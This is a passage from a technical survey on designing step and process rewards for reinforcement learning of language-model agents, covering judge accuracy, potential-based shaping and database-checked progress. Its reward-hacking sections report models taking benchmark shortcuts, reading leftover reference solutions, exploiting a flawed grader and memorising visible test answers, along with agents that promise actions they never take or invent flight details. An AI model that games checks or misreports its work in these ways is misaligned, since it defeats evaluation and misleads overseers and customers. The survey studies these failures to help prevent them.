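| DeepCoder-MT, 10 turns | 34.0% / 48.3% | 29.2% / 59.0% | 38.1% / 61.2% |
| BFCL, 24 turns | 3.0% / 26.4% | 2.5% / 30.2% | 8.5% / 30.8% |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries), 10 turns | 23.1% / 33.5% | 23.1% / 46.0% | 28.9% / 47.5% |

The agents trained with ordinary GRPO beat the untrained model in every environment when they had all their turns. With a quarter of the turns, they did no better than the untrained model, and almost five points worse on DeepCoder-MT. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but both the trained and untrained models scored well below the highest score achievable within that limit.

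The last column shows BudgetMix, the remedy Zhu and colleagues propose. For each group of rollouts, it draws a turn limit between 10% and 100% of the full one and tells the agent the limit. An agent that runs out of turns gets no reward. Averaged over two model sizes and three algorithms, BudgetMix beat ordinary training by 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns and by about 1.3 points with all of them. Average step quality stayed level or rose slightly during training.

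BudgetMix thus improved single steps without scoring them. When only two turns remain, an agent that wastes one can lose the whole outcome reward. BudgetMix had an advantage in the tests with few turns, because ordinary training never used such tight limits, but it also did no worse at full length. If an environment's steps are hard to check, varying the turn limit is easy to try before building a step reward, and it adds no extra reward for the agent to exploit.

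### How well do models judge steps?

Most agent environments have no exact step values, so designers often ask a language model to judge each turn. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of such judges covered here. People labeled 8,509 steps from 1,000 rollouts, in which five models answered questions, did online research, used software tools and served customers. A step got +1 if it advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. After a mistake, later steps that depended on it also got −1 until the agent corrected it. Two annotators gave the same label 89.1% of the time.

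Even these human labels do not track task success closely. In failed rollouts, 64.3% of steps were correct on BFCL and 47.3% were correct in customer-service conversations. The smallest of the five agents had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on hard tasks, before it could make more mistakes. Rewarding correct steps could therefore encourage an agent to quit early, even if every step were judged perfectly.

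Fan and colleagues then asked 20 language models to label the same steps:

| Judge | Agreed with the human label | Found the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

The second column overstates how well the judges do, because a judge that called every step correct would have agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time, based on the label shares that Fan and colleagues report. The last column matters more for credit assignment, since assigning an error to the wrong turn trains the wrong behaviour. That column also counts a judge as right when the judge finds no error in an error-free rollout. Newer models may do better, but the BFCL result with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that using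 a strong judge is not enough by itself.

The best proprietary judge and the best open-weight judge both gave too many +1 labels. They were least accurate on neutral steps, which they often labeled as progress. Using such a judge as a turn reward would encourage agents to farm reward by taking neutral steps.

Counting good steps has a similar problem because it favors longer attempts. Fan and colleagues used the labels to choose the best of eight attempts at research tasks. For all five judges, picking the attempt with the highest share of good steps worked better than picking the one with the most good steps. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports the same bias in a score for unfinished programming attempts. The score was designed to rank attempts that had reached the same step, but it was higher for longer attempts, which made it unsuitable as a general process reward.

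Combining step labels with the judge's prediction of the outcome did better than the prediction alone for every judge, by 1.9 to 15 points. The reported percentages are all consistent with a test set of 53 tasks, so the smallest gain would be one task.

Judges do much better on simpler errors when they know what to look for. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single mistakes in correct customer-support rollouts. A 14-billion-parameter judge that checked each step caught every mistake of four types and raised no false alarms on 100 clean rollouts. These mistakes left the final reply unchanged, so the same judge could not detect them when it saw only the customer's request and that reply. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the rollouts with mistakes, but it flagged the corresponding clean rollouts too. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate on matching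 clean rollouts.

For agents that operate a computer through its screen, judging whether the whole task succeeded is already difficult. *OSReward* (2026) found that judges mainly made the mistake of counting incomplete tasks as successes, because they relied more on the agent's written history than on the screen. On the hardest cases, their accuracy was close to chance.

These tests are useful for choosing a judge. In reinforcement learning experiments with phone agents, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that more accurate judges produced better agents. However, a judge's error rate depends on the rollouts it evaluates, and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that an error rate measured on one agent cannot in general be assumed to hold for another. Since training keeps changing the agent, a designer would have to measure the judge's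 error rate again on later rollouts.

### Which mistakes does training exploit?

A reward's error rate does not show how those errors will affect training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task that has an exact answer. A model explains why an access policy allows or blocks a request and cites the features that decided it. There are 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features matter. The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter models using flawed versions of this check as the reward, and scored every answer with the exact version as well.

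One flawed version of the reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. Its score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In one late answer, the model cited eight features where three were enough. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

Other flaws did less damage or worked differently. When only the right decision was rewarded, nearly every rollout soon earned the maximum reward, which left 137 of 150 training steps with no signal. Random errors weakened learning. A language-model judge did no harm in this task, apparently because it still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

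Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each flawed reward gave the worse of two explanations the higher score, and whether it tended to score too high or too low. These two measurements and a short pilot run predicted which kind of failure would follow. Among rewards that misranked explanations equally often, those that scored too high did more damage than those that scored too low, although later runs could not confirm the size of the difference. The experiments used single answers rather than long rollouts, but they suggest that leniency in step judges is more worrying than random disagreement with human labels, at least where the agent can learn the behaviour that the judge overrates.

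### Passing the check without doing the task

The second gap appears when an agent passes the benchmark in a way its designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. An agent could do each task honestly, or it could take a shortcut by using information that was not part of the task, skipping required work or interfering with the measurement. The table gives the share of runs in which selected models took a shortcut. The harder versions of the tasks required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts.

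| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

These rates count every run in which the agent took a shortcut, whether or not its final answer was right. When tasks depended on one another, the rate rose sharply in chains of five. Thaman points out that the fifth task is the first whose result the agent cannot check for itself. Closing off access to grading material and making the checks stricter cut the overall rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in task success (83.2% and 82.8%).

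Comparing the two DeepSeek models comes closest to testing the effect of training. They share an architecture and initial training on text, but DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. The difference between 0.6% and 13.9% cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because R1-Zero also skipped the training on examples, which may have taught V3 to work as instructed.

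More recent models have not moved steadily in one direction. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They counted a violation only if the record showed that the agent had knowingly used an improper method that affected its grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, violations often involved finding a reference solution left accessible in the environment.

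| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A model that stops using shortcuts may fail the task, which removes that task from the comparison. This explains little of Fable 5.1's improvement, because Fable 5 had violations on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. But the models ran with different software and network access, and developers change many parts of training between releases, so the table cannot show whether reinforcement learning caused either the rise or the fall.

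The rates also depend heavily on the environment. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Luo and colleagues found violations on 1.5% of tasks for Fable 5 and 12.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate there, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found faulty results in 67% of the runs it examined on one science benchmark and in none of 139 on another. A designer therefore needs to measure the rate in the training environment, since a model's record elsewhere is a poor guide to it.

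### Correct results with the wrong procedure

An agent can also pass a task's checks without meeting the intended goal, even when it isn't looking for a shortcut. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined conversations that passed the checks of Tau-Bench's airline and retail tasks. It used GPT-5 to judge whether the agent had followed the rules, reported the rules and the customer's data accurately, done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions.

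In both retail and airline tasks, about 27% of GPT-5's passes failed at least one of these tests. The share was 56% in retail and 38% in airline tasks for Kimi-K2-Thinking, and 76% and 78% for Mistral Large 3. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action and never carried it out, whereas Mistral often miscalculated refunds or invented flight details.

Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged airline passes by hand and confirmed 94% to 95% of them. They did not hand-check the passes that GPT-5 had cleared, so the true rates could be higher. The test treats a small misstatement as seriously as a forbidden refund, so the figures are best read as the share of passes with some fault.

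All three models had already been trained, so the study does not show that training on the Tau-Bench check makes these faults more common. But its results imply that if Mistral Large 3 were trained on the airline tasks with a reward of 1 for each pass, almost four in five of those rewards would at first go to conversations with a fault.

### What happens when an agent optimises the check

Tests of finished models show which behaviour a reward would reinforce, but not how fast that behaviour would spread. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) came closer by letting agents improve their programs against visible tests. Its 30 tasks ranged from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. Each visible test covered one feature, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would.

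Nearly all agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests but often much lower on the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the gap was about 43 to 48 points under all three search methods. The gap was larger for bigger programs, and further search did not reliably close it. In most cases, the agent had not cheated. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it handled each feature separately and could not combine them.

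Selecting by the visible score could also make the result worse. On a compiler task, one search produced a working compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search then selected a program that stored the answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. Adding visible tests that combined features narrowed the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues did not change the models' parameters, so the experiment shows the effect of selecting outputs by a proxy, not of training on it.

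A model can quickly learn a shortcut during training. In one experiment, researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose grader had a flaw that submitted code could exploit. Before training, the model exploited the flaw, or tried to, in 0.09% of answers. In every run without safeguards, it learned to exploit the flaw within about 80 to 100 training steps, and afterwards did so in 79% of test answers. The same training with the flaw removed left the rate near zero. Each problem took a single answer, so the experiment does not show how quickly a model learns a shortcut that takes many turns to find.

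## Which step rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

A step reward cannot change which policy is best if it adds the same total to every rollout of a task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) described a family of such rewards, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a number, its potential, that estimates how close the state is to the goal. The agent earns any rise in potential as reward and loses the same amount when it falls back or the rollout ends.

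### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent earned a reward whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it turned back, so it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, 2016).

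Klassen illustrates the problem with a short path. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move in the right direction earns an extra 3. A move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent without a turn limit does better going back and forth forever than finishing. If the move back also loses an extra 3, the pair loses 2 points in total, the same as without the extra reward.

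### Why the ranking of policies stays the same

When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is the potential and γ is the discount per turn, with γ = 1 meaning no discount. For a rollout that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted sum of these rewards is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

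Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence this term because it has not yet acted in s₀. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other reward added for moving between states may make a worse policy optimal.

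In the refusal task from earlier, the designer might set the potential to 0 at the start, 0.3 once the agent opens the right booking, 0.6 once it finds the condition that the booking doesn't meet, and 0 at the end.

| Turn | Potential before and after | Shaping reward, no discount | Shaping reward, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the booking | 0 → 0.3 | +0.3 | +0.27 |
| Finds the failed condition | 0.3 → 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.24 |
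| Gives its decision and ends | 0.6 → 0 | −0.6 | −0.60 |

Without a discount, the step rewards add up to zero. With a discount of 0.9, they become 0.27, 0.24 and −0.60, and their discounted sum is 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.24 − 0.81 × 0.60 = 0. The outcome reward arrives on the last turn, so without a discount the agent gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on that turn for correctly refusing and −0.6 for wrongly cancelling, which is still a difference of 1.

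Without a discount, an agent that goes from a potential of 0.3 to 0.6 and back gains 0.3 and then loses 0.3, so the loop adds no net reward. With a discount, a single loop can produce a small gain or loss, but later shaping rewards offset it. From any state s, the discounted shaping rewards still to come sum to −Φ(s), whatever the agent does next.

The same arithmetic removes the incentive to farm page rewards. Suppose the research agent's potential is 0.1 times the number of pages it has opened. The agent still earns 0.1 per page, but it loses the whole amount when the rollout ends. A correct answer therefore earns 1 in total whether the agent opened five pages or 39, and never answering earns 0. Fading the page reward produced the same totals, but it required the designer to choose a schedule.

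### Conditions that are easy to break

**The potential must be zero wherever a rollout ends.** *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for reaching them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with zero reward whenever γ exceeds about 0.1.

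The potential has to be zero at every ending, including when the agent runs out of turns. If the page-opening agent kept its potential at the 40-turn limit, never answering would again earn 4. Setting the last move's shaping reward to zero instead does not help, because the states just before the endings can also differ in potential.

**The discount in the shaping reward must match the one in training.** GRPO usually adds up rewards without a discount. If a designer computes the shaping rewards with γ = 0.9, a tenth of each potential fails to cancel. An agent that spends ten turns in states with a potential of 0.6 then loses 10 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.6 in reward, regardless of how well it does the task, so training favours agents that finish early or avoid promising states.

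**The potential must depend on the state, not on the kind of action.** In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) prove the cancellation result for language-model agents with a limited number of turns. They also prove that a bonus for an action such as "check" or "revise" can change the best policy. Suppose an agent scores 0.90 if it submits its draft at once and 0.85 if it first uses part of its budget on a needless check. A bonus of 0.1 for checking raises the second figure to 0.95, so the worse choice gets the higher reward. In their experiments, they set all potentials to zero and train only on the final score.

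This condition is less restrictive for a language model than it may seem, because the model's state includes the conversation so far. "Has opened the booking" is a fact about the state, so a designer can give it a potential, provided that the designer subtracts that potential from the agent's reward at the end. A one-time bonus that is never subtracted prevents farming but, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out, can still change which rollout the agent prefers. Reward code that language models write freely also carries no guarantee of leaving the best policy unchanged.

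**If the potential changes during training, the value added when the agent reaches a state must equal the value subtracted when it leaves.** Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the ranking of policies stays the same even if the potential never converges, as long as each state's potential comes from the time of the visit. Suppose a judge gives a state 0.3 when the agent arrives, and a revised judge gives it 0.5 before the agent leaves. If the designer subtracts 0.5, the agent loses 0.2 only because the judge changed. Language-model judges can give different scores to the same text, so the designer should save each score and use it for both the arrival and the departure.

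### What happens under GRPO

Ordinary GRPO compares the total rewards of rollouts that start from the same task. Without a discount, shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each total. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a constant shared by all rollouts of a problem drops out of the GRPO advantage. Correctly applied shaping therefore has no effect, so it cannot mislead the agent or help when every rollout in a group fails.

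If shaping does change these advantages, some term has failed to cancel. For example, *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) derives a reward for a model's reasoning from potential differences but keeps the potential of the finished response. The differences then sum to a score for that response. This score is an ordinary bonus on the final result, so cancellation no longer guarantees that the original ranking is preserved.

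Shaping can matter only if different turns get different credit. One way is to credit each turn with its own reward and all later ones, as MT-GRPO does. Before any normalisation, the credit for turn k is then:

outcome − Φ(s_k)

Here s_k is the state in which the agent chose its action. Subtracting its potential affects only the noise in the update, as do the earlier rewards that MT-GRPO leaves out. This can be valuable if Φ estimates the chance of success well. A failure from a state with a potential of 0.6 gives −0.6, and a failure from a nearly hopeless state gives −0.1. PPO gets roughly the same correction from its critic.

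But this kind of credit does not reward early progress. All rollouts have the same potential before turn 1, so the shaping part of that turn's credit is the same whether or not the agent opens the booking. Opening the booking adds 0.3 to the sum, but later shaping rewards subtract it again.

A designer could instead give each turn only its own shaping reward. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) assigns credit this way for agents that operate graphical interfaces. It normalises each step's process reward against all steps in the group, multiplies it by a weight and adds it to the outcome advantage. If the step rewards were potential differences, the agent would be rewarded directly for opening the booking. However, the last action would receive the whole deduction that offsets the earlier shaping rewards, even if that action was right.

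These credits add up to zero, but they still change the model. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a policy update multiplies each token's credit by the change that would make that token more likely. A credit of +0.6 for opening a booking and one of −0.6 for sending a final message act on different tokens, so they do not offset each other. The theorem is about maximising the total reward, which training no longer does.

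### How normalisation breaks the cancellation

Dividing each turn's rewards by their own standard deviation also breaks the guarantee. In the next example, all four rollouts fail. MT-GRPO normally has no turn reward at the last turn, but the example includes one because it cancels the earlier turn rewards.

| Rollout | Potentials | Shaping rewards | Total | Credit for turn 1 after normalisation |
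|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0 | +0.3, +0.3, −0.6 | 0 | +1.06 |
| B | 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0 | +0.3, 0, −0.3 | 0 | +0.10 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

The standard deviations at the three turns are 0.17, 0.15 and 0.29, so A's negative shaping reward at turn 3 is divided by a larger number than its earlier gains and doesn't fully cancel them. If D had succeeded, A's first turn would still get +0.56 after including the outcome advantage of −0.5, even though A failed. Omitting the last turn's shaping reward, as standard MT-GRPO would, is worse, because nothing then offsets A's earlier gains and A gets +2.37 from shaping alone.

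When the potentials are good, this may be what the designer wants, since A did get further than the others. But a bad potential now pushes training towards whatever it scores too highly, as any other turn reward would.

Dividing the rewards of all turns by the same standard deviation avoids this error. If the starting potential is zero, the average shaping reward over all steps is also zero, and the sums still cancel. But the division removes the scale of the rewards, which matters if each step gets only its own reward.

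*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested a reward of this kind. At each step, the agent predicted features of what it would observe next, such as its location. It earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction score since the previous step. These rewards could total at most 0.1 over a whole rollout, while success in the household game ALFWorld earned 10. The training algorithm compared each step's reward with those of all other steps in the group, up to 200 of them.

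Every run that kept this reward under ordinary normalisation collapsed, eleven in all, except in a synthetic environment, where learning only stalled. On ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting their observations almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. They had moved into situations where nothing surprising happened, which is what the "dark room" in the title refers to.

Wang traced the failure to groups in which every rollout failed. Rollouts in those groups differed only in their prediction rewards and a small penalty for invalid actions, and dividing by the standard deviation magnified these differences. Reducing the prediction reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 did not help. The advantages still reached about 7 to 9, and final success was 1% or less at all three weights. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agent did as well as one without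 the prediction reward, but no better.

This experiment does not contradict Ng and colleagues, because its potential scored the agent's own predictions and so depended on the policy, and because the last prediction kept its score instead of dropping to zero. The experiment does show that a small limit on the total reward offers no protection once the algorithm normalises individual steps.

### Keeping a process reward model from overriding a checkable answer

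A process reward model usually scores steps directly, without a potential function. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two methods for correcting such scores so that a checkable final answer still determines which policy is best.

Forbes and colleagues first measured the problem in VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 model responses to 5,750 questions. Each line of reasoning has a label of +1 or −1, and each response has a correct or incorrect final answer. They added the labels to a reward for a correct answer and looked for the highest-scoring response to each question.

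| Reward | Correct, top score | Correct, below top | Wrong, top score | Wrong, below top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| DELTA, an earlier correction | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| GRM (Generalized Reward Matching) | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS (Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping) | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

The 3.2% is clearer evidence of a problem than the 44.8%, because in those cases a wrong response had the highest score for its question. The 44.8% includes correct responses that scored below another correct response with more well-rated lines. Forbes and colleagues did not train a model, so the data show an incentive to hack the reward, but not how quickly a model would act on it. GRM and ADOPS have perfect results by construction.

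GRM subtracts a response's average step score from the score of each step. For example, four lines labelled +1, +1, −1 and +1 have an average of 0.5, so their scores become +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 and +0.5. The adjusted scores always add up to zero, so extra lines cannot raise the total. As with potential-based shaping, the correction therefore has no effect under ordinary GRPO.

Subtracting the average also doesn't work if the algorithm credits each step only with its own reward and later ones. The average depends on the whole response, so a high label on the last line lowers the rewards of the lines before it. If the algorithm leaves out those earlier rewards, the last of four lines keeps three quarters of its own label as credit, and the model again gains by writing a line the scorer rates highly.

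ADOPS changes scores only where they would alter the best policy. Suppose the best-rated correct response has a step total of 4 and earns 1 more for its correct answer, for a total of 5. ADOPS raises the total of every other correct response to 5 and lowers a wrong response with a step total of 9 to just below 5. All correct responses then tie for first place, while wrong responses keep some of their differences in score.

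That protects the best policy but not necessarily the next update. In a group with one correct response rewarded 5, one long wrong response rewarded 4.99, and two wrong responses rewarded 0, GRPO would give the correct response an advantage of +0.87 and the long wrong one +0.86, so training would encourage both almost equally. If every group contained a correct response, the small difference might eventually lead the model to favor correct responses, but a model trained for a few hundred steps could spend most of that time learning to write long wrong answers.

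### Potentials supplied by models

For many tasks nobody can write a formula for progress, but a language or vision-language model may be able to estimate it. If the conditions hold, errors in the estimates cannot change which policy is best, so a designer can use a cheaper or less accurate model than they would need if they used the estimates directly as the reward.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested this idea on simulated robot arms. A vision-language model with 8 or 16 billion parameters compared pairs of images and chose the one closer to a goal described in text. They then trained a smaller model on these choices to score single images. They scaled its score to between 0 and 0.9 and used it as the potential, which they set to zero at the end of each episode. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, so capping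 the potential at 0.9 kept the shaped reward for that step above zero.

They compared this method with a sparse reward for success and with RL-VLM-F, which uses the same kind of learned score directly as a reward. Here, RL-VLM-F also received the success reward. They trained each method five times per task. Shaping learned faster than the sparse reward on all five main tasks. RL-VLM-F did about as well as shaping on two of them, but its direct reward interfered with learning on the other three.

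The labels were often poor. In tests on each task, the vision-language models ordered the images correctly 48% to 75% of the time, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the first image. One model chose the second image in at least 80% of cases, regardless of which came first. On the two tasks where accuracy was no better than chance, shaping still did slightly better than the sparse reward.

Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with artificial labels of known accuracy and ran each setting 20 times on a door-opening task. Labels that were right at least 60% of the time sped up learning. Labels that were mostly wrong slowed it at first, but even when every label was wrong, the agent learned the task and eventually did better than with the sparse reward, perhaps because any shaping made it explore more. These agents controlled motors and learned with an algorithm that has a critic, so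 the speed-up may not carry over to language models trained with GRPO.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model to divide a task into subgoals and estimate, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential is this estimate multiplied by a constant. The authors checked the method on a three-state problem and found the same best policy under four potentials, including one with values 10 to 20 times the real reward.

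But that check had no changing subgoals, and the shaping rewards do not cancel out when the subgoal changes. Each shaping reward compares two states under the same subgoal. When the agent completes a subgoal, the potential rises from 0 to 1, and the next subgoal starts at 0 with no negative reward to offset that rise. With no discount and the constant set to 1, an agent that works through eight subgoals keeps up to 8 points in addition to the task reward, whether or not all eight were needed. In a test of the planner alone, its plans had eight subgoals on average, compared with about 3.6 in human-written plans.

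Using the new subgoal for the next state's potential would restore the cancellation, but the potential would then drop from 1 to 0 when a subgoal is completed, as if the agent had lost progress. A better potential also counts the subgoals already completed. According to Klassen, Ng and colleagues did something similar for an agent that had to collect numbered flags in order. Their potential used the number of flags collected so far to estimate the remaining distance.

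Hounwanou and colleagues have not yet tested whether their shaping speeds up learning. Scoring every step with a 14-billion-parameter model would have taken weeks on their hardware, so they turned shaping off in their only training experiment. The agent with a planner succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for the agent without one. However, the planner's subgoals never matched the phrases that the completion check required, so the agent with the planner stayed on its first subgoal throughout.

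### What a bad potential can still do

The theorem compares policies by their expected return. It does not show which policy training will reach, or how soon. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) shows how shaping affects training in Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state. An agent with a fixed potential learns exactly as it would if it received no shaping reward and started with the potentials as its estimates, which experience then gradually corrects.

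Wiewiora notes that the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions when initial estimates are too low, but grows only polynomially when the estimates are optimistic and the environment is predictable. A language-model agent has far too many possible states to visit them all, so a potential that draws it away from solutions may keep it from finding any before training ends.

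The best first guess is the value of each state under perfect play. Klassen points out that shaping with this potential makes every state's remaining value zero. A correct action then earns zero reward on average and a mistake is penalized immediately, so the agent hardly needs to look ahead. Nobody has these values at the start of training, and even estimating the current model's chance of success takes a lot of compute.

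Singh and colleagues estimated that chance by having the model complete partial mathematics solutions several times, and they credited each part of a solution with the change in the estimate. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method was 1.5 points more accurate than plain GRPO after the same number of updates. But the extra completions used 91% of all generated tokens, and the method ended 14.3 points behind plain GRPO when both used the same number of tokens and 7.8 points behind when both trained for the same time. Crediting individual steps may help more in a long agent task than in a short solution, but replaying an agent's environment from the middle of a task also takes more resources than continuing a text.

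A correctly shaped reward also keeps every fault of the original reward. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, it is unhackable with respect to the outcome check because it ranks all policies in the same order, but it is no closer to the intended objective than the check is. If the answer key for an airline task calls for a certificate that the rules forbid, handing it out remains part of the best policy, and a good potential helps the agent learn to do so sooner. Adding "has obtained confirmation" to the potential also wouldn't give the agent a lasting reason to ask before it cancels, because the shaping would subtract that reward by the end of the episode. The designer has to change the outcome reward to make asking worthwhile in itself.

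## Can the environment itself say which steps were good or bad?

A shop's database records whether an item is in the cart, regardless of what the agent writes. If a program can read such records, a designer can reward steps for what they changed without asking a model to judge them. The records can also show that the agent broke a rule. Rewards based on either kind of evidence have improved training in experiments, but they depend on the environment working correctly and on checking conditions that match the task.

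### Progress in a database

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) generates 500 artificial websites, including shops, banks and government services. Each site has 15 to 30 pages, a database and a set of tasks. For each task, the paper turns the definition of success into conditions that a program can check in the database, the session data or the page.

One task is to buy a wireless mouse for less than $30 and place the order. The program checks whether the agent has opened the right product, whether the product's price in the database is low enough, whether the cart contains it, whether the checkout form is valid, and whether the order has the status "placed". Progress is the weighted share of conditions that hold, and the reward for a step is:

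success + 0.5 × (progress after − progress before) − 0.2 × rejected − 0.01

Success is 1 when the step completes the task and 0 otherwise. Rejected is 1 when the simulator refuses an invalid change to the database. The last term is a small cost for every step. If all five conditions have equal weight and the price condition counts once the agent opens the product, a successful purchase looks like this:

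| Action | Conditions met | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a wireless mouse | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Open the $24.99 mouse | 2 of 5 | +0.2 |
| Add it to the cart | 3 of 5 | +0.1 |
| Open the cart, then the checkout | 3 of 5 | 0 |
| Complete the form | 4 of 5 | +0.1 |
| Place the order | 5 of 5 | +0.1 |

Adding 1 for success and subtracting 0.07 for seven steps brings the total to 1.43. Putting the wrong mouse in the cart earns no reward, even though the page looks much the same. Removing the right one subtracts 0.1, so the agent can't raise its total by adding and removing it repeatedly. Training discounts rewards by 1% per step, which leaves a gain of 0.001 per loop, but the penalty of about 0.02 for the two steps outweighs it.

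The penalty for rejected changes is less fair, because a rejection can be the simulator's mistake. In this simulator, a language model works out how an action such as placing an order changes the database, and a program then checks the proposed change.

Zhang and colleagues call their measure a progress potential, but they do not subtract it when the rollout ends, so the reward can change which policy is best. Suppose agent A completes 50% of its tasks and meets no conditions in the rest, while agent B completes 45% and stops after filling in the checkout form in the rest. Ignoring step penalties and discounting, A's average reward is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, while B's is higher, at 0.45 × 1.5 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.895, even though B completes fewer tasks.

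With the progress reward, the agent completed 58.7% of tasks on websites it had not seen in training, compared with 42.6% when Zhang and colleagues rewarded only success. On existing benchmarks, the gains were 3.9 points on part of WebArena, 6.6 points on WebShop and 6.9 points on MiniWoB++. The agent was a small network with fewer than 10 million parameters that chose among the elements of a page. A large language model that already completes some of these tasks may gain less.

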